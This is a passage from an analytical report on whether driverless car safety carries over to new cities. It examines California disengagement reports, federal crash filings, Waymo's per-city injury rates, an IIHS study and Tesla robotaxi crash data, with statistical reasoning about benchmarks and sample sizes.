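Wayve's earlier move from Britain to the United States gives some idea of what controlled tests might show. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company's model did worse at first on American roads, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of local data.

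## What can disengagement reports show about new cities?

Companies that tested in California had less choice about which results to publish than Wayve had with its tour. From 2014 until April 2026, they had to report their test miles and disengagements to the state every year. But the reports were a poor test of how well a system transfers to new cities, mainly because companies didn't have to name the city where a car disengaged.

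### What did companies have to report?

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a switch back to manual driving only if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. A similar definition covered test cars with nobody at the wheel. Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 for the year ending November 30.

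Each entry described the circumstances, such as weather, traffic or construction, and recorded whether the software or a person ended the automated driving. The location field listed only the type of road: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. A takeover in downtown San Francisco and one in a San Diego suburb would both appear as "street". A company could name the city in its description, but the rule didn't require it.

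The mileage figures had even less detail. Companies gave each car's monthly total but not the types of road it had driven on, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). In *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (2025), Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban found that 82% of reported disengagements happened on streets. Without mileage by road type, this doesn't show that streets are harder than highways. If the cars also drove 82% of their miles on streets, they disengaged no more often per mile there than elsewhere.

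The reports also left out a great deal of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, systems below Level 3, and cars operating under a deployment permit. A company needs a deployment permit to charge for driverless rides, so a service's miles dropped out of the reports once it became commercial. By June 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 150 million driverless miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, but it reported only about 3.3 million test miles for the last reporting year.

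Companies logged a combined total of more than 9 million test miles in California from December 2024 to November 2025. The total was 4,498,066 the year before, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and more than 9 million the year before that. Cruise's halt and Waymo's move to paid service probably explain much of the drop. Most of the recovery came from driverless test cars, whose mileage rose from 552,895 to the 4.192 million reported by the California State Assembly. The totals depend heavily on which permits companies hold, so they are a poor measure of how much self-driving cars drive in the state.

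### The latest figures

*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives figures from DMV files for three of the companies that tested most in the last reporting year.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
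| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These miles add up to 4.7 million, close to the statewide total for cars with a safety driver, so the figures apparently leave out driverless testing.

Zoox reported three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Part of the gap could be luck, because Zoox had only 20 disengagements and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. The difference in permits probably matters more. Waymo does its routine driving in California under a deployment permit, and the reports leave those miles out, so they cover its tests of new vehicles and new roads. Zoox had no such permit, so its reports included its routine driving. A company whose service succeeds can therefore end up with a worse disengagement figure, because its easiest miles are no longer counted.

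Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. At the earlier rate, its cars would have disengaged about 77 times in 2025, not 244, so chance can't explain the drop. Consumer Watchdog, which was opposing a ballot measure sponsored by Nuro's partner Uber, took the drop as a sign that Nuro's technology wasn't ready for taxi service. That may be right, but the average could also have fallen because Nuro moved its cars to harder streets.

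### How harder streets change the average

Suppose a self-driving system disengages once per 20,000 miles on easy roads and once per 1,000 miles on hard ones. If a fraction *h* of its miles are hard, its average number of miles per disengagement is

$$M(h) = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-h}{20{,}000} + \dfrac{h}{1{,}000}}$$

Raising the share of hard miles from 10% to 50% lowers the average from about 6,900 miles per disengagement to about 1,900. The reported figure falls by 72% even though the system drives exactly as well as before on each kind of road.

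The average distance between disengagements can even fall while the driving improves. Suppose a system improves by 50% on both kinds of road, so that it goes 30,000 miles between disengagements on easy roads and 1,500 on hard ones. If the company also raises its share of hard miles from 10% to 50%, its average drops from 6,900 miles to under 2,900.

A shift to harder roads could account for Nuro's whole decline. If its cars disengaged once per 5,000 easy miles and once per 500 hard miles in both years, an increase in the share of hard miles from 16% to 75% would produce almost exactly the reported figures. Those rates are invented, and such a large shift may be unlikely, but the mileage reports don't rule it out.

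This is a serious problem for judging transfer, because a company that enters a new city usually also changes its mix of roads. The software looks as if it has transferred badly if the company starts downtown, and well if it starts in a suburb with wide, quiet streets. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a disengagement rate reflects the test conditions as well as the system, and concludes that the reports can't support safety comparisons between operators.

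### Who decides what counts?

Two companies might count disengagements differently even on identical roads, because each has to decide for itself what a disengagement is, as The Robot Report noted of the 2023 filings. In its report for 2016, Waymo wrote that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these events routine. When companies exclude so many events, small differences in judgment can change the count substantially. If one company dismisses 98% of its takeovers as routine and another dismisses 96%, the second will report twice as many disengagements for the same driving.

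The DMV has described the rule in two conflicting ways. Waymo's 2016 report quotes the agency as saying it worded the definition so companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine ones. The text of the rule supports the first description. Since the agency has described its own rule inconsistently, companies may well have applied it inconsistently too.

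Some companies replay a takeover in simulation to find out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, recommends this in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), because safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uneasy and are often wrong about the danger. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it is less suitable for deciding what to report, since the simulator may be wrong about a new city.

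The disengagement rate also depends on how readily safety drivers take over. In Kohanpour and colleagues' data, test drivers started 77% of the disengagements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the software stays the same. In a new city, drivers might start out wary on streets they don't know, then relax over a few months and take over less often, which could make it look as if the company had adapted its software to the city. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive at the time, told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate also puts pressure on the drivers. That pressure is a safety problem if it makes a driver hesitate to take the wheel.

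Companies can also choose where to drive the miles they report. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told The Verge in 2020 that if he wanted to look good, he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere. The reports contain no evidence that a company did this, but they would look the same if one had.

The companies made several of these criticisms themselves, though not consistently. Waymo announced in early 2019 that its miles per disengagement had improved from 5,600 to 11,000. A year later it said that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

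Defenders of the reports answered that a flawed public record is better than none. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog argued that California's rules were the only reason the public could know what companies were doing on public roads. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomy, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies complained about missing context while giving too little detail about their own disengagements.

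McPherson has a point, since the rule asked for a plain-language account of every event, and a company that thought its number misleading could have explained it there. Simpson's argument is a good reason to collect the reports, and the written descriptions can reveal specific faults, such as the cases Templeton found where Waymo's cars failed to detect something. But the averages still aren't comparable, and the DMV has said that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

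### Did the figures predict who would succeed?

In 2019 Waymo's test cars drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise's drove 12,221. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) likewise found that both companies had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years to November 2019. Waymo drove more than 1.4 million miles in California in 2019, according to The Robot Report, so its figure comes from roughly 110 disengagements. Chance alone could have moved that figure by about a fifth, more than the gap between the two companies, so they were tied on this measure.

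Four years later, Cruise had stopped all driverless operation, while Waymo was expanding. Adjusting for road difficulty would have made the prediction worse, because it would have put Cruise above Waymo. Claims Journal reported that Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View. Later reports gave no warning either. The Verge reported that Cruise reached 42,202 miles per disengagement in 2021, more than three times its 2019 figure.

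The reports count how often a safety driver takes over, so they did not reveal Cruise's critical weakness, which was how its car behaved after a rare kind of collision with nobody at the wheel. A safety driver would probably have kept the car still after the impact, and the reports would have recorded the takeover as one more disengagement.

Still, the figures had some predictive value when the gaps were large. Templeton wrote in February 2019 that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, and that Zoox was approaching them. All three went on to carry passengers without a driver. Apple, which reported 118 miles per disengagement in 2019, did not. Road mix or cautious drivers can easily explain a twofold or threefold difference, but not a hundredfold one. Moving a competent system to a new city may well change the figures by only two or three times.

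### Would trouble in a new city have shown up?

Suppose Waymo's test cars disengage once per 20,000 miles in familiar Californian cities and twice as often in a new one, where they drive 10% of their test miles. The statewide average falls only 9%, to about 18,200 miles per disengagement. With 174 disengagements a year, chance can move that average by about 15%, so nobody reading the report would notice that the cars disengaged twice as often in the new city.

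If the new city supplied half the miles, the average would fall by a third, to 13,300. An outsider would notice the change but would still have to find out where the cars had been driving, then rule out harder roads, new vehicles and nervous drivers as explanations. The best evidence would come from a company known to have tested in only one city, like Cruise in 2019, that then added a second while keeping the same cars and drivers. Even then, the reports would support only a rough conclusion, such as that the software did not perform ten times worse in the new city.

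San Diego could have been a useful case because Waymo moved there from two Californian cities it knew well, but nearly all of its supervised preparation took place between the end of the disengagement reports and the start of their replacement. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, the month Waymo announced its San Diego testing. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets August 26 as the start of the monthly reports that replace them, and Waymo invited its first San Diego riders six days later.

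The California DMV now requires companies to report the location of each system failure that makes a driver take over during supervised testing, with coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 meters. Companies must report these failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise. Commercial services must now report immobilizations and total miles every quarter, so the reports also cover driving under a deployment permit.

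Test mileage is still reported without a location, but the entries for hard braking include the car's identification number and coordinates. If the mileage files identify cars in the same way, a researcher may be able to work out which city a car was in and assign its miles there. This would leave out cars that never braked hard, making every city's record look worse than it is.

The new definition may also exclude some relevant failures. It defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably. If the car misreads how San Diego drivers merge and the safety driver steps in as a precaution, a company could say that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. Under the old rule, it would have had to report the takeover if safety required it. We would expect this kind of misjudgment from a driving policy that transferred imperfectly to a new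 city, so the new reports may show more clearly where failures happen but include fewer of the relevant ones.

Neither system covers testing outside California, and 12 of the 15 cities where Waymo carries passengers are in other states. Claims Journal noted in its report on the 2019 figures that Arizona and Florida had become popular for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. The California reports have some indirect value for cities in other states, because Waymo's cars share software and a perception fault found in San Francisco could also exist in Tampa. But a low disengagement rate in San Francisco is no evidence that the cars can handle snow in Denver. The main public evidence for cities outside California is the federal crash records.

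## Do crash rates hold up from one city to the next?

Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In all five areas, the cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the cars' highest rate is less than twice their lowest. This is the best public evidence that the service keeps its safety record in a new city once Waymo has prepared for that city. But Waymo publishes no rates for the ten cities where it started service in 2026.

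### What must companies report?

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid a report by handing control to a safety driver at the last moment. A crash also counts if the car's braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. But if a car illegally passes a school bus or enters a flooded road without a collision, the incident does not appear in these reports.

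A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is struck. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it reports only crashes in which its car hit something or was the only vehicle.

Raw crash counts from old and new cities are hard to compare because companies had to report any damage before June 16, 2025, but can now leave out some minor crashes. Waymo had to report a light bump from behind when it was new in San Francisco, but it usually doesn't have to report the same bump in Miami. Such bumps are common. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. The newer cities will therefore seem to have fewer crashes even if the cars drive as before. The driverless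 car will also seem to hit others in a larger share of crashes, because the new rule drops crashes with low-cost damage only when someone else hit the driverless car. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones for this reason. It expects the change to have no effect on its counts of injuries and airbag deployments, so those are better outcomes for comparing cities.

The files also need a lot of cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems (ADS) to 2,450 separate crashes by removing duplicates, parking-lot incidents and cases where the system was off. Companies also record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote", so an analyst who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

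Tow counts are also a misleading measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang attributes the gap to companies towing any car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. If a company tows cars more readily in a new city, its crashes there will look more severe.

### How do analysts build a human benchmark?

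Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash by using police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash, but the mileage total includes both cars' miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the lower figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

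Waymo also corrects the injury benchmark for crashes that are not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Police records would then contain 68% of the true total, so the correction is to divide by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary locally. If 20% of injury crashes went unreported in one city and 45% in another, the correct increases would be 25% and 82%. Raising both benchmarks by 47% would create a difference between the cities that has nothing to do with driving.

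The last adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Taxis spend more time on dense streets than the average car does, and those streets have more crashes. Waymo divides each area into cells of about half a square mile and computes

$$B = \sum_i w_i \, b_i$$

where *b*ᵢ is the human crash rate in cell *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose the human rate is 5 per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people drive a quarter of their miles downtown, the ordinary benchmark is 2.75. If Waymo drives half its miles there, its adjusted benchmark is 3.5.

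When Waymo introduced this adjustment in October 2024, its injury benchmark rose by 29% and its airbag benchmark by 18%. The change makes Waymo look better, but leaving it out would be worse because Waymo would then be comparing downtown taxis with suburban commuters. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day because it lacks data on human mileage by hour. The benchmarks also don't cover appreciable snowfall.

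### Waymo's record in five areas

The table covers all 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had published through June 2026. Rates are per million miles. An injury crash is one in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, reported an injury of any severity. In the last two columns, Waymo's rate comes first and the human benchmark second.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Reduction | Airbag crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
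|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.30 / 1.32 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.32 / 1.93 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.28 / 1.23 | 0 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0.23 / 2.77 | 0 / 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.01 / 0.21 |

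These rates correspond to about 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If the true rate were the same everywhere, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 19% of the time. So the figures don't show that Waymo drives worse in any of the five areas.

Los Angeles comes closest to an exception, with a crash rate about 50% higher than Phoenix's. That difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance on its own, but the pair was chosen after seeing the results, as the two most different of the three large areas, and pairs chosen that way often look significant by chance.

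The airbag figures vary even less between cities, from 0.23 to 0.32, though Atlanta's comes from only two crashes. They are useful because an airbag deploys whether or not anyone reports a minor injury, and whether or not the Waymo is carrying passengers. If cars in a newly opened city drive more of their miles empty, the injury rate there will fall without any improvement in the driving, because an empty car has nobody aboard to injure.

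Only about 50 million of the 271.3 million miles were driven before 2025, so most of the miles in every area come from fairly recent software. This reduces one of the problems with treating launches as natural experiments.

### Why is the percentage reduction a poor measure of transfer?

Waymo's overall figure is an 82% reduction in injury crashes, and by area the reduction ranges from 65% to 90%. Most of that range comes from differences among the human drivers Waymo is compared with, so the larger reduction in San Francisco than in Los Angeles doesn't necessarily mean the system transferred much better to San Francisco.

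Suppose Waymo's cars had exactly 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in every area. The reduction would then be

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{1.95} = 66\% \text{ in Phoenix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{0.67}{6.71} = 90\% \text{ in San Francisco}$$

That range covers almost all of the variation in the real data, even though it comes from a system that performs identically everywhere. The percentage reduction can even rank cities in the wrong order. Waymo's injury rate is 45% higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, yet its reduction is larger in Atlanta (87% against 71%) because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in Atlanta.

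Waymo's crash risk does not rise in proportion to the human risk, so comparing it with human drivers does not reliably correct for any extra danger on the streets of a city such as Atlanta. If the two rose in proportion, Waymo's crash rate would be the same fraction of the human benchmark in every city, but the fraction runs from 10% in San Francisco to 35% in Los Angeles, a much wider spread than that of its crash rates. Whatever makes human drivers crash more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix affects Waymo's cars far less.

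The types of crash may explain this. Over the same miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The difference was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 169 expected of human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Those 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most rear-end crashes, the driverless car is hit from behind. Jang found that among the more serious ones, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead only about 12% as often as another vehicle struck them from behind. The remaining injury rate therefore depends a good deal on how closely other people follow, and it could rise in a city where more drivers tailgate, even if the self-driving system drove just as well there.

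### What would the five rates predict for a sixth city?

A simple forecast treats the five injury rates as a sample and asks where the next one is likely to fall. It uses logarithms because crash rates can't be negative and tend to differ by multiples. The natural logs of the five rates have a mean of −0.399 and a standard deviation of 0.221. Converted back, the mean is a rate of 0.67, and the 95% prediction interval is

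$$\exp\left(-0.399 \pm 2.78 \times 0.221 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}\right) \approx 0.34 \text{ to } 1.31$$

The standard multiplier for a sample of five is 2.78. The square root accounts for both the uncertainty in the mean and the spread between cities.

Even the upper end of the forecast, 1.31, is below the lowest of the five human benchmarks, 1.95. A prepared service in a sixth city would therefore probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which supports the preparation claim fairly well. The move could still raise Waymo's injury crash rate considerably, since 1.31 is nearly twice its usual rate.

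All this assumes that the next city and the first five are random draws from the same pool. But Waymo chose the first five, probably expecting to do well there, so their rates are a poor guide to an average American city. They are a better guide to the next city Waymo chooses, if it chooses the same way. Waymo has begun choosing differently, though, since Denver, unlike the first five, has regular snow.

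Insurers face this problem when they have to price coverage in a city where a company has barely driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, combined each city's own record with the average for the others. In simplified form, the weight on the city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2 + 1}$$

where *N* is the number of crashes recorded there and *τ* measures how much log crash rates truly differ between cities. With seven crashes and a *τ* of 0.3, the city's own record gets 39% of the weight. The more crashes a city has recorded, or the more cities really differ, the less the forecast borrows from elsewhere.

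Jang applied a fuller version of the model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, over about 116 million miles. It gave no city's own record more than 46% of the weight, and forecasts that also used data from other cities did much better than those that did not.

Jang also tried to make the model give more weight to data from similar cities, judging similarity by road layout, population density and past human crashes. This should help if, for example, Waymo's performance in Dallas is closer to its performance in Phoenix than in San Francisco. But Jang calculated that the benefit would be detectable only with about twelve cities. Waymo now serves more than twelve cities but publishes crash rates for five.

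### How many miles does a new city need?

About two million miles in a new city would usually be enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, assuming a human benchmark of 3.77 crashes per million miles and a true Waymo rate of 0.67. Checking whether the cars drive as well there as in the old cities takes far more miles. If Waymo's rate doubled to 1.34, an analyst would need about 13 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A company entering a new city could therefore truthfully announce that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers long before anyone could tell that its crash rate had doubled.

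In Atlanta, Waymo's cars were in seven injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33 to 1.67 injury crashes per million miles. That range is entirely below the human benchmark of 6.44, but it includes both half and double Waymo's usual rate.

Serious injuries are rarer, so they take even longer to measure. Waymo has had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which its tables show as a 100% reduction. To see how much a count of zero proves, suppose the true rate is *R* per million miles. The chance of no serious-injury crash in *m* million miles is *e*^(−*Rm*). Any rate that makes this chance less than 5% is implausible, so the upper limit is

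$$e^{-Rm} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of underestimating the danger. A two-sided interval splits that risk between its two ends, which raises the upper limit to 3.69/*m*.

| Area | Miles with no serious-injury crash (millions) | One-sided upper limit | Two-sided upper limit | Human benchmark |
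|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers by both the one-sided and the two-sided limit. In Austin, the one-sided limit shows that they are safer but the two-sided limit narrowly does not, so the conclusion depends on the choice of statistical convention. In Atlanta, the cars had no crashes, but their underlying crash rate could still be well above the human rate.

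Waymo (2026) presented Atlanta as a clear illustration of consistent safety when it added the area to its analysis in June. It said that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove there by the end of March, while its cars had none. But a typical driver would also have had a 30% chance of having none over that distance. By the end of June, the expected number had risen to 1.9, which still left a 15% chance of having none.

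The claim of consistency is much stronger for ordinary injury crashes and airbag deployments, for which Waymo's Atlanta results were already statistically significant. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in the same announcement that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. That is reasonable if the conclusion is that the cars are safer than human drivers, but less so if it is that they drive equally well everywhere.

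Waymo's figures put its Atlanta total at 5.4 million miles at the end of March 2026 and 8.6 million three months later. At that pace, the total would pass 13.6 million in November, which would be enough to bring the one-sided limit below the benchmark if no serious crash had occurred.

### What did the independent study find?

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from July 2021 to December 2024 and estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

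The three researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless total, whereas Waymo added unreported crashes to the human one. They judged from the companies' written accounts whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes across all companies, and 64 of those 159 involved a driverless Waymo. They then compared Waymo's rate with the rate of police-reported crashes across each wider urban area, again excluding freeways.

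| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Injury crash rate, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 / 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 0 / 1.42 |

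Waymo had no advantage over human drivers in Austin, but this is weak evidence that its advantage disappears in new cities because the result comes from only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above. If the cars' underlying crash rate in Austin were the same as their average across all four cities, they would still have had a 16% chance of at least two crashes in so few miles.

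Waymo's own Austin figure, an 84% reduction, doesn't contradict this. It counts only injury crashes, and neither of the two crashes in the IIHS study caused a reported injury. It also covers 38 times as many miles as the study, nearly all driven after the study ended.

San Francisco is harder to explain because the two estimated reductions, 35% and 90%, are far apart despite a decent sample of 16 million miles. Much of the gap arises because the estimates measure different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures also show a large reduction in San Francisco, 76%.

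Most of the remaining gap comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's injury benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. The rate for Waymo's cars is also higher in Waymo's analysis, at 0.67 compared with 0.31 in the IIHS analysis, partly because Waymo counts injuries so slight that most people wouldn't call the police.

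The IIHS injury figures are another reason not to judge how well a system transfers between cities by the percentage reduction. The IIHS reductions are almost equal, at 81% in Phoenix, 77% in Los Angeles and 76% in San Francisco, while those in Waymo's analysis range from 65% to 90% across the same three areas. The IIHS figures come from only 14 injury crashes, so their closeness may be partly luck, but a different benchmark can clearly change which city looks best.

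Crash rates in the study also changed over time, whether because of the software or something else. Between 2023 and 2024, Waymo's overall crash rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. Both drops were larger than the 2024 gap between the two cities, and San Francisco's was more than twice as large. Comparing San Francisco in 2024 with Phoenix in 2023 would therefore make San Francisco, the harder city, look slightly safer.

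The researchers' judgments about which crashes people would report are the study's weakest point. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test and classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its overall rate would still be about 61% below the human rate. But the reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 19%, so the San Francisco result is less certain.

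The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Waymo as saying that the study confirmed its earlier analyses. The study does confirm that the cars crashed less often overall, but Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations. IIHS also says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

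### What do federal reports show in the newer cities?

Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers for Miami, Orlando, Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa, Denver or Las Vegas. The last four had no public riders before September 2026, so they would not be expected to appear in data that end in June, but Miami's cars had been driverless since November 2025.

The mileage for the newer cities is also missing. Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles equals the sum for the five established areas, so it apparently excludes all driverless miles in the newer ones. Waymo disclosed more about Atlanta. By June 2025, a year before it had enough data for a comparison, it was publishing the miles driven there and stating that it had reported no crashes. It could publish the same figures for Miami now.

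The federal files record where crashes happened, so anyone can count those in Miami or Dallas, but the count alone doesn't show whether the cars drive worse there. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes that IIHS judged possibly reportable, 32 were in San Francisco, five in Austin, one in Phoenix and three elsewhere. Without Cruise's mileage in each city, nobody can tell whether its cars drove much worse in Austin than in Phoenix or drove five times as many miles there.

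Jang made a useful comparison that doesn't need mileage, looking at the mix of crash types instead of their rate. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share involving only one vehicle was 19% to 56% as large as among human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large. Both findings held under several definitions of a reportable crash, although the one about turns relies more heavily on a language model's reading of the reports.

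The same method could compare Miami with Phoenix if the 2025 reporting thresholds were first applied to both cities. If cars in Miami hit poles or misjudged left turns in an unusually large share of their crashes, that would suggest a specific skill had not transferred. The comparison would not show whether crashes were more frequent overall. Jang's comparison can't test this because the human data end in 2024, before Waymo opened in any of the newer cities.

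Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require mileage reports by month, location and type of operation, which would let readers calculate a rate from each of these counts.

### What do Tesla's crash reports show?

Tesla's early record as a taxi operator covers only one city. Electrek counted 17 crashes from July 2025 through March 2026, all in Austin and all with a safety monitor in the car. The count gives no evidence about driving without a monitor or in Dallas, where Tesla later expanded.

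*Tesla Robotaxi NHTSA Data* (2026), a post by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, describes two more crashes between mid-June and mid-July 2026 and blames the other driver for both, but doesn't give the city. The attribution of blame also deserves caution, because companies write the accounts in the federal files. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the automated car had done the striking. A language model given only the companies' accounts identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them.

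For most of this period, outsiders couldn't read Tesla's crash accounts. According to Electrek, the company had marked all of them as confidential, which other operators did not do systematically. The remaining fields in the reports gave only basic facts, such as a collision with a fixed object at 17 miles per hour or with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled the reports with the accounts visible.

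The crash accounts changed what readers could conclude. EVWire reports that several crashes involved another vehicle hitting a stopped Tesla, and that the average speed was 5.9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. In one, the employee drove the car over a curb and into a metal fence. With the account hidden, that crash would have looked like a failure of the self-driving software.

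The most widely quoted crash rate for Tesla's service is one crash per 57,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) calculated from 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 29 even if the mileage is exactly right. Fortune compared it with Tesla's claim that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about four per million miles. But the comparison is biased against the taxis, because the federal files include contacts at 1 or 2 miles per hour that human drivers rarely report.

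Another problem is that the estimate is based on paid miles, but the crash count includes some crashes in cars with no passengers. If Tesla's taxis drove as many unpaid miles as paid ones, the true rate would be about 8.8 crashes per million miles.

Waymo's federal reports are a better comparison for Tesla than human drivers are. Jang reports 648 Waymo crashes in 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million, including crashes from the period when companies had to report any damage. Tesla's rate looks about three times Waymo's using Fortune's mileage figure, or 1.6 times if Tesla drove twice as many miles, and Tesla's monitors presumably prevented some further crashes. The evidence favors Waymo, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because Tesla's mileage is unknown.

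None of this measures how well Tesla's system transfers from one city to another. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without breaking them down by city.

Tesla's crash reports don't allow a fair comparison between Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, its other early market, either. The Bay Area cars had a human at the wheel, and if their software counts as Level 2, the federal order doesn't require Tesla to report crashes that cause only property damage. A scrape that is reported in Austin would then go unreported in the Bay Area, so the Bay Area would look safer even if the cars drove identically in both places.

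## Which failures came to light after the move to new cities?

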